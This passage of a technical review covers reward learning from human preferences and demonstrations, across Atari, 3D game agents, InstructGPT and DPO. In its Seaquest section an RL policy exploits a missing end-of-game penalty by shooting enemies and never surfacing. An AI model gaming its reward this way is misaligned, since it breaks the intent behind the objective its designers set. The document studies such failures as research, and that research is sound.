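In seven games, the policy trained on the learned reward scored less than DQfD did on the true reward. It reached 79% of DQfD's score in Beamrider, between 60% and 65% in Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, about 30% in Hero and Breakout, and 4% in Seaquest.

Ibarz and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to their method because their 6,800 pairs cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the policy's experience, while DQfD received a reward at every step. They think a fair test would show DQfD the reward in only 1% of steps, and they expect it would then play very badly. One of the peer reviewers disagreed. The synthetic annotator reads the game's score, so the method may simply be reconstructing that score, in which case DQfD with the true reward is the right comparison. Both arguments are reasonable. The team's test would measure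 how well the method uses scarce feedback, while the reviewer's, which the table reports, measures how much performance the policy loses when it receives the score only through pairwise comparisons.

DQfD's "true reward" was a compressed version of the score. Hester and colleagues replaced each reward $r$ with the logarithm of $1 + |r|$, keeping the original sign, so rewards of 10 and 25,000 became 2.4 and 10.1. The agent can still learn from these values that the second event is worth about four times as much as the first, whereas a single comparison shows only which event is better.

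In Pong and Private Eye, the learned reward led to better play than the true one. Christiano and colleagues also found that 1,400 synthetic labels gave slightly better results than the true reward on simulated robots. They suggest that a learned reward may be easier to optimise because it is also given for behaviour that usually comes just before a success. This could explain the result in Private Eye, where points are rare, but the two Atari studies also used different settings, and neither isolated the cause.

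### Why the policy failed at Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The policy did not learn to surface in any set-up.

Ibarz and colleagues trace this to the missing end-of-game signal. Normally, an agent that runs out of oxygen in its last submarine can't score any more points. In this experiment, a new game began immediately, so the agent could keep scoring. The only penalty was a small one from the annotator, and the policy could make up for it by shooting enemies during the time it would have spent surfacing. The reward model also undervalued rescued divers, so the policy had little incentive to surface.

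The failure therefore comes partly from the experimental design. On a real task, trainers could tell the policy when an episode ends, but the arbitrary constant in the learned reward would then matter.

### How closely the learned reward followed the score

A low score can have several causes. The reward model may not fit the labels, or the policy may fail to maximise a good reward. When people give the labels, they may also make mistakes or want something other than points.

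To separate these causes, Ibarz and colleagues took a policy and reward model from the end of a successful run, fixed both, and let the policy play. They divided its play into stretches of equal length and added up the true and the predicted reward in each. If the two rewards agree perfectly, then

$$\text{predicted total} = a \times \text{true total} + b$$

for some positive $a$ and some $b$, and all the stretches lie on a straight line when plotted. The values of $a$ and $b$ don't matter, because comparisons leave the scale of the reward and its constant undetermined anyway.

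They did this for stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and of 1,000 steps, a little over a minute. With synthetic labels the two rewards agreed reasonably well in most games, and better over the longer stretches. One reason is that the reward model can give its reward before the game awards the points. If it rewards getting a key 20 steps early, when the character starts to climb towards it, the prediction and the points will usually fall into different 25-step stretches, but almost always into the same 1,000-step stretch.

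Small errors in the reward model also average out over time. In Q\*bert, a reward model trained on people's labels could not distinguish covering one tile from covering two over 25 steps, but over 1,000 steps it tracked the score about as well as the model trained on synthetic labels. Hero showed a similar pattern. In Enduro, the learned reward agreed well with the score even though the model mispredicted many individual labels.

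The team concludes that, with synthetic labels, a poor reward model was not the main cause of low scores in most games. In Beamrider, for example, the reinforcement learning algorithm was probably the limiting factor, because DQfD reached only 5,170 on the true reward, while the policy-gradient agent of Christiano and colleagues scored 10,000 from comparisons alone.

This test is fairly lenient, though. The team used the best of the three runs with synthetic labels, and the stretches of play came from a policy trained alongside the reward model, so they resembled behaviour the annotator had already labelled. A reward model's output can track the score on such behaviour and still be a poor training signal for a different policy. When Ibarz and colleagues froze their best reward models and trained new policies on them from scratch, performance was much worse in three games. McKinney, Krueger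 and colleagues also found that learned rewards can fail to train new policies, and recommend testing for this routinely (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, 2023).

### "Superhuman" play

The abstract reports "strictly superhuman performance" in two games, Pong and Enduro. The human baseline was the game tester who recorded the demonstrations, and this tester was weak at both games. The tester's best score was 0 in three games of Pong and 803 in five games of Enduro. Q-learning on the true score, without demonstrations, had already beaten the tester in both. The result shows that the method can surpass its demonstrator, which pure imitation could not do, but it is weak evidence about the limits of human play. In Breakout, the policy's average of 85 was also above the tester's best score of 79, but the team did not count it as superhuman.

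The same problem affects much of the Atari literature. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that the usual human baseline is closer to a beginner's score. On a scale where random play is 0% and that baseline is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. They compared Rainbow, then a leading agent that learned from the true score, with the world records. Its median result was 2.8% of the record, and it beat the record in 3 of 58 games. Later agents beat the usual baseline in all 57 games of the standard set, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that they were still far from superhuman when measured against the records.

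Toromanoff and colleagues also note that Atari games are deterministic, so a policy can score well by memorising a sequence of actions. To prevent this, they recommend repeating the previous action at random a quarter of the time. Under stricter rules that included this one, Rainbow's median fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the world record. Ibarz and colleagues varied only the start of each game, by adding up to 90 idle actions. Their scores might therefore be somewhat lower under the stricter rules, especially in Montezuma's Revenge, where the policy relies heavily on the demonstrator's route.

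### Ideas that did not help

Ibarz and colleagues tried five changes that brought no significant improvement overall: sharing weights between the policy and the reward model, starting the reward model from layers trained on photographs, giving it actions as input, comparing pairs of demonstration clips, and phasing out the large-margin loss. They also tried semi-supervised learning, which uses the millions of unlabelled frames as well as the labelled clips, but it made training less stable and hardly reduced the number of labels needed.

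For the policy, they tried *distributional* reinforcement learning, in which the network predicts the distribution of possible future rewards instead of the average. They hoped this would make the policy less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, but they could not get training to stabilise. Distributional learning is one of the most useful components of Rainbow, which learns from a fixed, known score, so the difficulty may have come from combining it with a reward that changes every round.

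The result on semi-supervised learning does not hold in general. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) used the reward model to predict which clip in an unlabelled pair would be preferred, and treated the prediction as a label if the model gave it a probability of at least 99%, or 99.9% in some tasks. They also randomly cropped the clips in each pair to slightly shorter stretches and kept the label, assuming that a small shift would not change anyone's preference. With a few hundred synthetic labels on a complex robot-arm task, the method reached a success rate of nearly 100%, compared with about 50% for the same algorithm without these additions. It also improved learning from camera images.

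Park and colleagues used a different technique from the one that failed in 2018, and they did not test it on Atari. Ibarz and colleagues suggested that the games might cause the problem, because a tiny change on the screen, such as a character touching a key, can change the reward completely. It is also unclear whether confident predictions would help where most pairs are ties, since Park and colleagues' rule always picks a winner.

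### Later evidence on combining the two kinds of feedback

The main finding, that demonstrations and comparisons work better together than either does alone, has since gained theoretical support. Macuglia and colleagues measure *regret*, the total amount by which the policies tried during training fall short of the best one. For their algorithm, which searches only among policies close to the clone, they prove a bound of the form

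$$R_T \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{T\,\log\!\left(1+\tfrac{T}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of comparisons, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any situation and action. The $\tilde O$ notation omits constants and slowly growing factors. With 1,000 comparisons, increasing the number of demonstrations from 5 to 500 cuts the second term by a factor of ten but only about halves the first. More demonstrations therefore reduce how much must be learned from the comparisons, with diminishing returns.

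They also tested the algorithm on two small discrete worlds, a simulated arm and a simulated four-legged robot, with 20 runs of each. In all four, it had lower regret than cloning alone or comparisons alone. Poorer demonstrations narrowed the search less and so helped less, which fits the Enduro result. However, these tasks are much simpler than Atari, and the algorithm must start with a good set of features for describing trajectories, which nobody has for a game like Montezuma's Revenge.

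Other researchers accept combining demonstrations with preferences but criticise doing so in separate stages. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this limits how much the two kinds of feedback can reinforce each other, and proposes learning from both at once. According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), pretraining on demonstrations and then fine-tuning on preferences works well in practice, but the system may forget or never use information that appears only in the demonstrations.

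In the Atari protocol, this criticism applies more to the reward model than to the policy. The policy keeps every demonstration in its replay buffer and imitates them until training ends. The reward model trains only on labelled pairs. Without automatic labels, it learns nothing directly from the demonstrations and has to score the expert's moves in rooms that its training clips don't show.

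## Two complete runs in 3D game worlds

Departing from the Atari protocol, two studies in 3D games built the reward model from the cloned policy's network, which had already learned from human play, and gathered labels in one or two large batches instead of throughout training. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), Jelley, Cao and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran each stage once in a console game. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to follow people's instructions in a simulated house, and for one task they collected a second round of labels.

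### Bleeding Edge: cloning in two steps

Each match in Bleeding Edge, a team game for the Xbox, starts on a small island with three jumppads, which launch players onto different parts of the main island. People use all three, but Jelley and colleagues wanted a policy that always takes one particular jumppad, from any of four starting points. A good player reaches it in about ten seconds, but pressing buttons at random never works. The policy sees only the screen image, ten times a second, and controls 12 buttons and two joysticks.

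The team first trained a network with 103 million parameters to imitate 71,940 recordings of players, or 9,875 hours of play. The network's input is the last three seconds of the game. This policy reached one of the jumppads in 56% of 1,000 test runs, most often the middle one. The team attributes many of the failures to differences between the recordings and the tests. The recordings show thirteen characters in many costumes, while the tests used only one character, Ninja. Each test also began with an empty history, which was rare in training.

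They then fine-tuned the policy on 300 successful runs by Ninja, 100 to each jumppad, and the success rate rose to 89%. A network of the same size trained only on the 300 runs failed about 20% of the time and favoured fewer jumppads. When the pretrained policy missed a jumppad and hit the wall behind it, it could turn round and come back, although none of the 300 runs showed this, while the other policy kept running into the wall. The team noticed this while watching runs and did not count how often it happened, but it illustrates how broad demonstrations can limit compounding errors.

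### A reward model built on the policy

The fine-tuned policy then played 2,400 runs, 1,000 for training reward models and 1,400 for testing them. A synthetic annotator ranked runs that reached the chosen jumppad highest, followed by runs that reached another jumppad, then runs that reached none. Within each group, it ranked faster runs higher.

A ranking of $n$ runs gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so 15 runs give 105 and 1,000 runs give 499,500. Many of these comparisons are redundant because they can be inferred from others. Fifteen runs have 15! possible orders, so ranking them provides at most log₂ 15! ≈ 40 bits of information, or less than half a bit per comparison.

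To build the reward model, the team froze the fine-tuned policy and passed each run through it. The policy's transformer turns every step into 1,024 numbers, and a small trainable network combines those from all the steps into one score for the run. The team trained this network with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. For comparison, they built a second reward model on a fixed random transformation of each image.

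The model built on the policy was more accurate at every number of labels. It predicted over 90% of the test comparisons correctly after training on about 100 labels, and almost all of them after training on 500,000. The model with random features was erratic. For the right jumppad, its accuracy fell as it received more labels, to about 20%, far worse than guessing. The team suspects that it learned the wrong rule, because 84% of the runs that reached the right jumppad came from a single starting point. A model can fit many of those labels by ranking short runs from that point higher, whichever jumppad they reach.

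Freezing the weights may have avoided the instability that Ibarz and colleagues found when they reused the policy's weights, though this network was also much larger and had learned from far more play. The test's baseline is weak because it compares the policy's features with random ones rather than with features a reward model learns from the labels. The test therefore shows that a cloned policy contains information useful for judging behaviour, but not how many labels this saves over ordinary training.

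### Why the right jumppad was harder

For reinforcement learning, the team used REINFORCE, with the reward model's score for a run as the reward for every action in it. The policy played 9,600 runs, about a day of game time, and the team updated it after every 16 runs, 600 updates in total. They trained only the final layers, after the transformer. They didn't need a KL penalty, probably because they trained so little of the network.

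The policy learned to reach the left jumppad consistently when that was the target, although this took most of the 600 updates. Its success rate for the right jumppad was only about 40% by the end of the day.

Training stalled because the fine-tuned policy rarely succeeded from the right-hand side of the island. Half of all runs start there, but they made up only 1% of the policy's runs that reached the right jumppad. If 300 of every 1,000 runs reach the right jumppad, only three of the roughly 500 that start on the right-hand side do so, a success rate of 0.6%. A batch of 16 runs contains about eight from that side, so one of them succeeds roughly once in 20 updates. REINFORCE therefore had almost no successful runs from that side to reinforce. A policy that always succeeded from the left-hand side and never from the right would average 50%, which is close to where training stalled.

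Fine-tuning on the 300 chosen runs had caused part of the problem, even though the runs were evenly divided among the jumppads. It made the policy more reliable but reduced the variety of routes it took. When the team instead applied reinforcement learning to the policy from before this fine-tuning, the policy improved more evenly at reaching both jumppads, but learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate.

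To fix this, the team fine-tuned the policy on its own best runs, a step they call *preference fine-tuning*. The reward model scores the runs it was trained on, and the policy clones the top 20% before reinforcement learning begins. That gives 200 examples from 1,000 runs, but only three from 15. For the left jumppad, this step improved later training with every reward model the team tried. For the right jumppad, it raised final success to nearly 100% within the same day of play when the team used the reward model trained on the most comparisons.

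It is less clear why this worked for the right jumppad. Almost all of the best runs must also have started on the left-hand side, so the policy could have learned little from them about how to get there from the other side. The policy may have learned a general tendency to head for the right jumppad and applied it from new starting points. That would have given REINFORCE the occasional successes it needed, but the team did not test this explanation.

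### Playhouse: judging moments within one episode

Playhouse is a simulated home full of toys and furniture. One player, the setter, makes requests, such as "put the ball in the box", or asks questions, and the other, the solver, responds by moving, handling objects or writing. Abramson and colleagues cloned a policy from recordings of two people playing together, then had people play as setters with the policy as solver. In some sessions, a second person watched the policy and took over when it failed. Like DAgger, this produced demonstrations of what to do in situations caused by the policy's mistakes.

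Two five-minute episodes are hard to compare because their rooms, requests and conversations differ, and even two that began the same way would soon diverge. The team therefore asked annotators to watch one episode at a time and mark when the solver made progress towards the current request or moved away from it. If the request was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom would each count as progress, and picking up something else would count as regress. Annotators made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

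### From marks to a reward

A mark can be read as a comparison between two moments. Let $U(t)$ be a network's estimate of how well the episode is going, based on everything up to time $t$. If an annotator marks progress between an earlier time $t_1$ and a later time $t_2$, the situation at $t_2$ is the preferred one. The Bradley-Terry model gives this preference the probability $\sigma(U(t_2) - U(t_1))$, where σ is the logistic function. Taking the negative logarithm gives the *inter-temporal Bradley-Terry* loss:

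$$
\text{loss} =
\begin{cases}
-\ln \sigma\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big) & \text{if all marks in between are progress} \\
-\ln \sigma\big(U(t_1) - U(t_2)\big) & \text{if all are regress} \\
C\,\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big)^2 & \text{if there are none}
\end{cases}
$$

The last line keeps $U$ level while nothing noteworthy happens, and $C$ sets the strength of this effect. Training skips any pair of moments that has both kinds of mark between them.

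Suppose the solver picks up the duck, which is marked as progress, and then drops it on the floor, which is marked as regress. If $U$ is 0 at the start, 1.2 with the duck in hand and 0.5 after the drop, the loss is −ln σ(1.2) = 0.26 for the first change and −ln σ(0.7) = 0.40 for the second. No label compares the start with the end, because there is both a progress mark and a regress mark between them.

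The reward at each step is the change in this estimate,

$$r_t = U(t+1) - U(t).$$

The rewards over an episode add up to $U(T) - U(0)$, the total improvement, because the intermediate values cancel. In the example, the policy gets 1.2 for picking up the duck and −0.7 for dropping it, which total 0.5. It earns nothing by standing still in a good situation. Taking differences also removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in an ordinary reward model, because adding the same number to every $U$ doesn't change any reward.

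This reward model also started as a copy of the cloned policy, but the team kept training all of its weights. Besides training it on the annotators' marks, the team continued to train it on imitation and taught it to recognise whether an image and a piece of text came from the same episode. For about a third of the episodes, a program also created a false example by swapping in a request or an answer from a different episode. The team also tried a simpler network that predicts the annotators' marks directly and used its predictions as rewards, but this produced a significantly weaker policy.

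### Cloning and reinforcement learning together

People could not be present throughout reinforcement learning, so the program replayed recordings of setters. It rebuilt the original room and repeated the setter's words and movements while the policy acted freely. A replayed setter cannot answer a question or react to a mistake, so the policy could not learn real conversation this way.

Each training batch contained equal amounts of human play and of the policy's own play. The main terms of the loss were

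$$
L = L_{\text{clone}}^{\text{move}} + 5\,L_{\text{clone}}^{\text{lang}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{move}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{lang}},
$$

where "move" refers to physical actions and "lang" to words. Smaller additions included a slight KL penalty, which the team needed only for the decision of when to speak. Relative to reinforcement learning, imitation has a weight of 2 for movement and 50 for language. This may be one reason why reinforcement learning improved physical tasks much more than answers to questions.

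In live sessions, people judged 89% of the final policy's interactions successful. The paper reports this as both 92% and 93% of the human level, which implies human solvers succeeded about 96% of the time. The final policy finished tasks faster than the cloned one. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, cloning had stopped improving, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The policy also did better than a purely cloned one with more than twice as many parameters.

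Another agent was trained on the true rewards of six scripted tests, and it did well on those tests but poorly on requests that people had made up. For open-ended requests, a learned reward based on human judgement was therefore more useful than an exact reward for a narrow set of tasks.

The team ran a second round of labelling only for the tower-building task. They first collected and annotated 55,000 episodes of the cloned policy, fitted a reward model and trained a new policy. They then collected and annotated another 66,000 episodes from the new policy, added them to the data and repeated the training. Each round improved the results, and the second policy scored higher than people on the same test. But the second reward model had also learned from more than twice as many episodes. Without a run that added 66,000 more episodes of the cloned policy instead, we can't tell how much of the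 second round's gain came from labelling newer behaviour.

The team also warns that this feedback may produce short-sighted agents. Annotators find it easiest to judge what has just happened, and every mark counts equally. A policy may avoid a step that often receives regress marks even when it is the only way to the goal, much as progress ranking penalises necessary backtracking. The discount factor of 0.96 also favours short-term rewards, because a reward 50 steps away counts only 13% as much as an immediate one.

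### What each study needed and left untested

| | Bleeding Edge | Playhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Source of feedback | A program that ranked up to 1,000 runs | People who marked 364,690 episodes |
| Cloned network in the reward model | Frozen | Trained further |
| Reward | One score per run | Change in $U$ at every step |
| Weights that reinforcement learning changed | The final layers | The whole network, while cloning continued |
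| Reward model retrained on new behaviour | Never | Once, for tower building |

The Bleeding Edge study needed few labels because its task is short and its goal was to reinforce a behaviour the policy already showed about a third of the time. The runs used to train the reward model included the desired behaviour, so the model never had to score anything very new. The study does not test human labels, which can contain mistakes and disagreements. It also does not test the obvious, simpler alternative of cloning only the 100 chosen runs that reached the preferred jumppad.

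Playhouse is better evidence that the method works with real people and varied requests. It is much harder to tell from Playhouse how much feedback the method needs, because the team did not measure how performance depends on the amount. Five million marks were enough, but far fewer might have been too. Neither study compared its single large batch of labels with the continuous labelling used in Atari, so they show only that frequent relabelling isn't always necessary.

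### What newer agents have changed

General models now supply much of what these teams had to collect. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned a small Gemini model on human play in ten virtual worlds, including Playhouse, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. The agent roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to human players. Two Gemini models without this training succeeded only 3.2% and 7.0% of the time, so general models still needed practice with the controls.

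The team then let the agent improve in ASKA, a Viking survival game absent from its training, without giving it any demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. The team used human preferences only to adjust the scoring instructions, which required a small set of compared pairs instead of millions of marks. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent initially reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter, and eventually on all of them. These scores are weak evidence by themselves because the same model also provided the rewards. But when people directed an agent improved in this way, it got much further in the game than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

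Jelley and colleagues write that their method is hard to use more widely because it needs a great deal of human play from the same game, and because modern games are slow and expensive to run. Newer work has reduced both obstacles. *NitroGen* (2026) cloned a single policy from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, which improved success rates on unseen games by up to 52% over training from scratch. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) improved a Minecraft policy entirely inside a learned simulation of the game. The resulting agent was the first to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. SIMA 2 also practised in worlds generated by Genie 3. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Genie 3's successor in *Genie 4*.

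Cloning followed by reinforcement learning is still common in games, but often a program checks for success in place of a preference model. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, describe Gamer, which trained on about 3,400 hours of play before this kind of reinforcement learning. Between the first stage of imitation and the end of training, its success rate on two held-out quests rose from 34.4% to 80.0% and from 47.9% to 83.6%. They also report that four Gemini 4 Argon agents defeated Minecraft's final boss by writing programs that controlled their characters, so a strong general model can now complete a long game if it has a convenient interface. Small trained policies still have an advantage when speed matters. When games kept running while the model computed its next action, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on four benchmarks fell by 34.5 points to 17.6,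 while an early version of Gamer lost 4.4 points and scored 29.5.

Some reward models in robotics now also compare moments within one episode. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, describe Robo-Dopamine, which compares the situation before and after a movement and returns a score between −1 and 1. *Event2Reward* (2026) likewise trains its progress estimate partly on relations between observations. But when Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models on videos of real robots, they found that step-by-step rewards more closely followed how far along an attempt was than whether the task's conditions were met. Playhouse's marks carry a similar risk, because the later moment in a successful episode is nearly always preferred. Regress marks and the penalty on unmarked stretches work against this, but Abramson and colleagues did not measure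 how much of the learned reward reflects only the passage of time.

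## The same sequence in language models

Chat assistants learn through the same stages as the game-playing policies, and most of the terms carry over directly:

| In a game | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Starting situation | The prompt |
| Observation | The prompt and the answer so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Trajectory | The complete answer |
| Demonstration | A written answer, from a person or a stronger model |
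| Behavioural cloning | Supervised fine-tuning on those answers |
| Reward at every step | Usually one score, after the last token |

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same parallel and says the two stages differ mainly in their data, with the first using expert answers and the second using the model's own.

The reward model scores each answer only once, so the arbitrary constant in the learned reward is harmless. Adding 5 to the model's output raises every answer's score by 5, regardless of length.

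### What text pretraining adds

Before cloning begins, a language model has learned to predict an enormous amount of ordinary text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, at each stage. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). Cloning took 4.9, or 0.13% of the pretraining compute, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%.

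In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstrations had to lead the policy to the first key, because random button presses never did. Random tokens would never form a readable summary either, but a pretrained model sometimes writes one. Pretraining therefore solves much of the exploration problem before anyone writes a demonstration.

Pretraining on text doesn't reliably make a language model do what a user asks. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments. InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned from GPT-3, wrote the story. More than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English, so it had apparently learned something general about following instructions. But the team chose this prompt as an illustration and did not measure how often this happens. InstructGPT often answered in English when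 the instruction was in another language.

### Comparing two answers

Two answers to one prompt start from the same place and attempt the same task, unlike two Atari clips or two Playhouse episodes, so any difference between the answers comes from the policy. Trainers can also sample as many answers to a prompt as they want.

The comparison is fairer, but slow. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) needed thousands of hours of labelling to collect 64,832 comparisons of short summaries. If the total was 2,000 hours, annotators made about 32 comparisons an hour, against 750 in Atari. Annotators also disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. In one case, a bride-to-be had written about feeling nervous before shopping for a dress. Four annotators preferred a summary that covered her situation but got a detail wrong, while three preferred an accurate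 one that left out most of her situation.

### The summarisation study

Stiennon and colleagues began with 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and used them as demonstrations for the cloning stage. Annotators then compared pairs of summaries. The team trained reward models on these comparisons and optimised the policies with PPO and a KL penalty. They collected labels in large batches and retrained on all the labels gathered so far, rather than labelling continuously as in the Atari work.

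In about 44% of the comparisons, people judged a human-written summary against a model's. The Atari study also paired demonstrations with the policy's behaviour, but it automatically labelled the demonstration as better. People preferred a large cloned model's summary to the human-written one 43% of the time, so the automatic rule would have mislabelled nearly half of that model's pairs.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, while a cloned model ten times its size beat them 43% of the time. Part of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap between cloning and training on comparisons. After adjusting for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons still beat the human-written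 summaries about 65% of the time. Annotators gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7, compared with 20% for its cloned counterpart and 23% for the human-written summaries.

The demonstrations were ordinary summaries written by Reddit users. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend as many hours collecting better demonstrations as they spent collecting comparisons. Their study therefore shows that training on comparisons improved on a model that imitated ordinary summaries, but not that comparisons were a better use of the money than better demonstrations.

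### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback:

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

Each ranked prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer could appear in up to eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step fixed this. It also took less compute, because the model had to process each answer only once. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training at the larger size could be unstable.

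Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter cloned policy, which better shows what the later stages added to cloning. On tasks that should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

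The model got worse at some other things. Without a remedy, reinforcement learning lowered its scores on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues therefore kept training on ordinary text at the same time, maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\ln \pi(x)\right].$$

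The first part of the objective is the KL-penalised reward, and the second rewards the policy for still predicting its pretraining text, much as the Atari agent kept imitating its demonstrations. Adding the second part reduced all the performance losses and raised sentence completion above GPT-3's level, though reading comprehension and translation remained somewhat worse. Strengthening the KL penalty instead never fully restored reading comprehension, and it greatly reduced the reward. That makes sense if the lost skills came from pretraining, because a penalty measured on customers' prompts does little to protect behaviour on other text.

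### Why the reward model should add nothing

Training a reward model and then fine-tuning the policy against it often works better than direct preference optimisation (DPO). This is odd because both methods learn from the same labels. Training a reward model can lose some of the information in those labels but can't add any, and the policy's new answers contain no new human judgements.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the puzzle precise. Leave out the cloned policy for simplicity, and treat the logarithm of an answer's probability as its reward. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model directly to the labels then gives some policy $\hat\pi$. The longer route first fits a reward $r$ and then looks for the policy that maximises expected reward plus randomness, which is

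$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

If the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the policy, the best-fitting reward is $r(y) = \ln \hat\pi(y)$. Exponentiating this reward gives the probabilities $\hat\pi(y)$, which already add up to 1, so reinforcement learning returns the directly fitted policy $\hat\pi$. If direct fitting gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, fitting a reward and then running reinforcement learning also gives 0.6 and 0.4. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result with a KL penalty. They also prove that a simplified SPIN makes the same updates, on average, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

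Their experiments did not follow the theorem. They used the Reddit summarisation data and started the reward model from the same cloned policy as DPO, with the same labels and one extra layer. For the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst with DPO's own loss. The two routes therefore differed only in their training pairs. The conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

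| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the original labels | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with a second pass | 52.2% | not reported |
| New answers ranked by the reward model, starting from the clone | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| New answers ranked by the reward model, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Further training with the reward model improved even a policy that had already learned from every label.

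### Judging may be easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. A better constraint on the policy can't fully explain the result, because both routes used the same constraint. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply made the optimisation easier. The reward model also improved the DPO policy when all the labelled answers came from the cloned policy, which suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on reward models making better use of varied data.

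They favour the explanation that a network that judges outputs well is simpler than one that produces good outputs. In a maze, for example, a network can recognise a successful route by learning only that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To walk the maze, it must learn the right direction at every junction, and the labels have to cover them all. Fitting a policy directly to the labels means searching through all policies. The two-stage method first finds a simple reward that fits the labels, then considers only policies that are best for some such reward. This set is much smaller, so fewer labels should be enough to find a good policy.

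The theorem still holds in principle, because the two networks can represent the same functions. But training tends to find simple functions first, and a function that is simple as a reward may be complicated when expressed as token probabilities. Reinforcement learning turns the reward function into those probabilities.

This explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested it in two ways:

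- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens there is almost nothing to plan. The reward model improved the DPO policy by about one percentage point at most.
- **A reward based on word overlap.** ROUGE-L measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in the human-written one. A perfect judge would have to know that summary, and a policy that knew it could simply copy it out. The reward model brought no improvement.

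On normal summaries, by contrast, the longer route led by 10 to 12 points whether the team used all the labels or a small fraction of them. The team expects this lead to disappear with unlimited data. Reward models much smaller than the policy also identified good summaries about as well as larger ones did, which fits the idea that summaries are simple to judge.

### Replies and rival explanations

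The reward implied by a DPO policy often judges new answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a DPO policy can learn to judge answers without learning to produce good ones, which directly challenges one proposed explanation for this gap. To rank correct answers clearly above wrong ones, the policy only needs to make them more probable than they were under the clone, by a constant factor. Raising a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to twenty in a billion can be enough, though the policy will still practically never write it.

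Experiments with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, confirmed this. These cycles are easy to check but hard to find. The policy's implied reward distinguished real cycles from false ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than a separate reward model's 98.0%, but the policy itself never produced a correct cycle.

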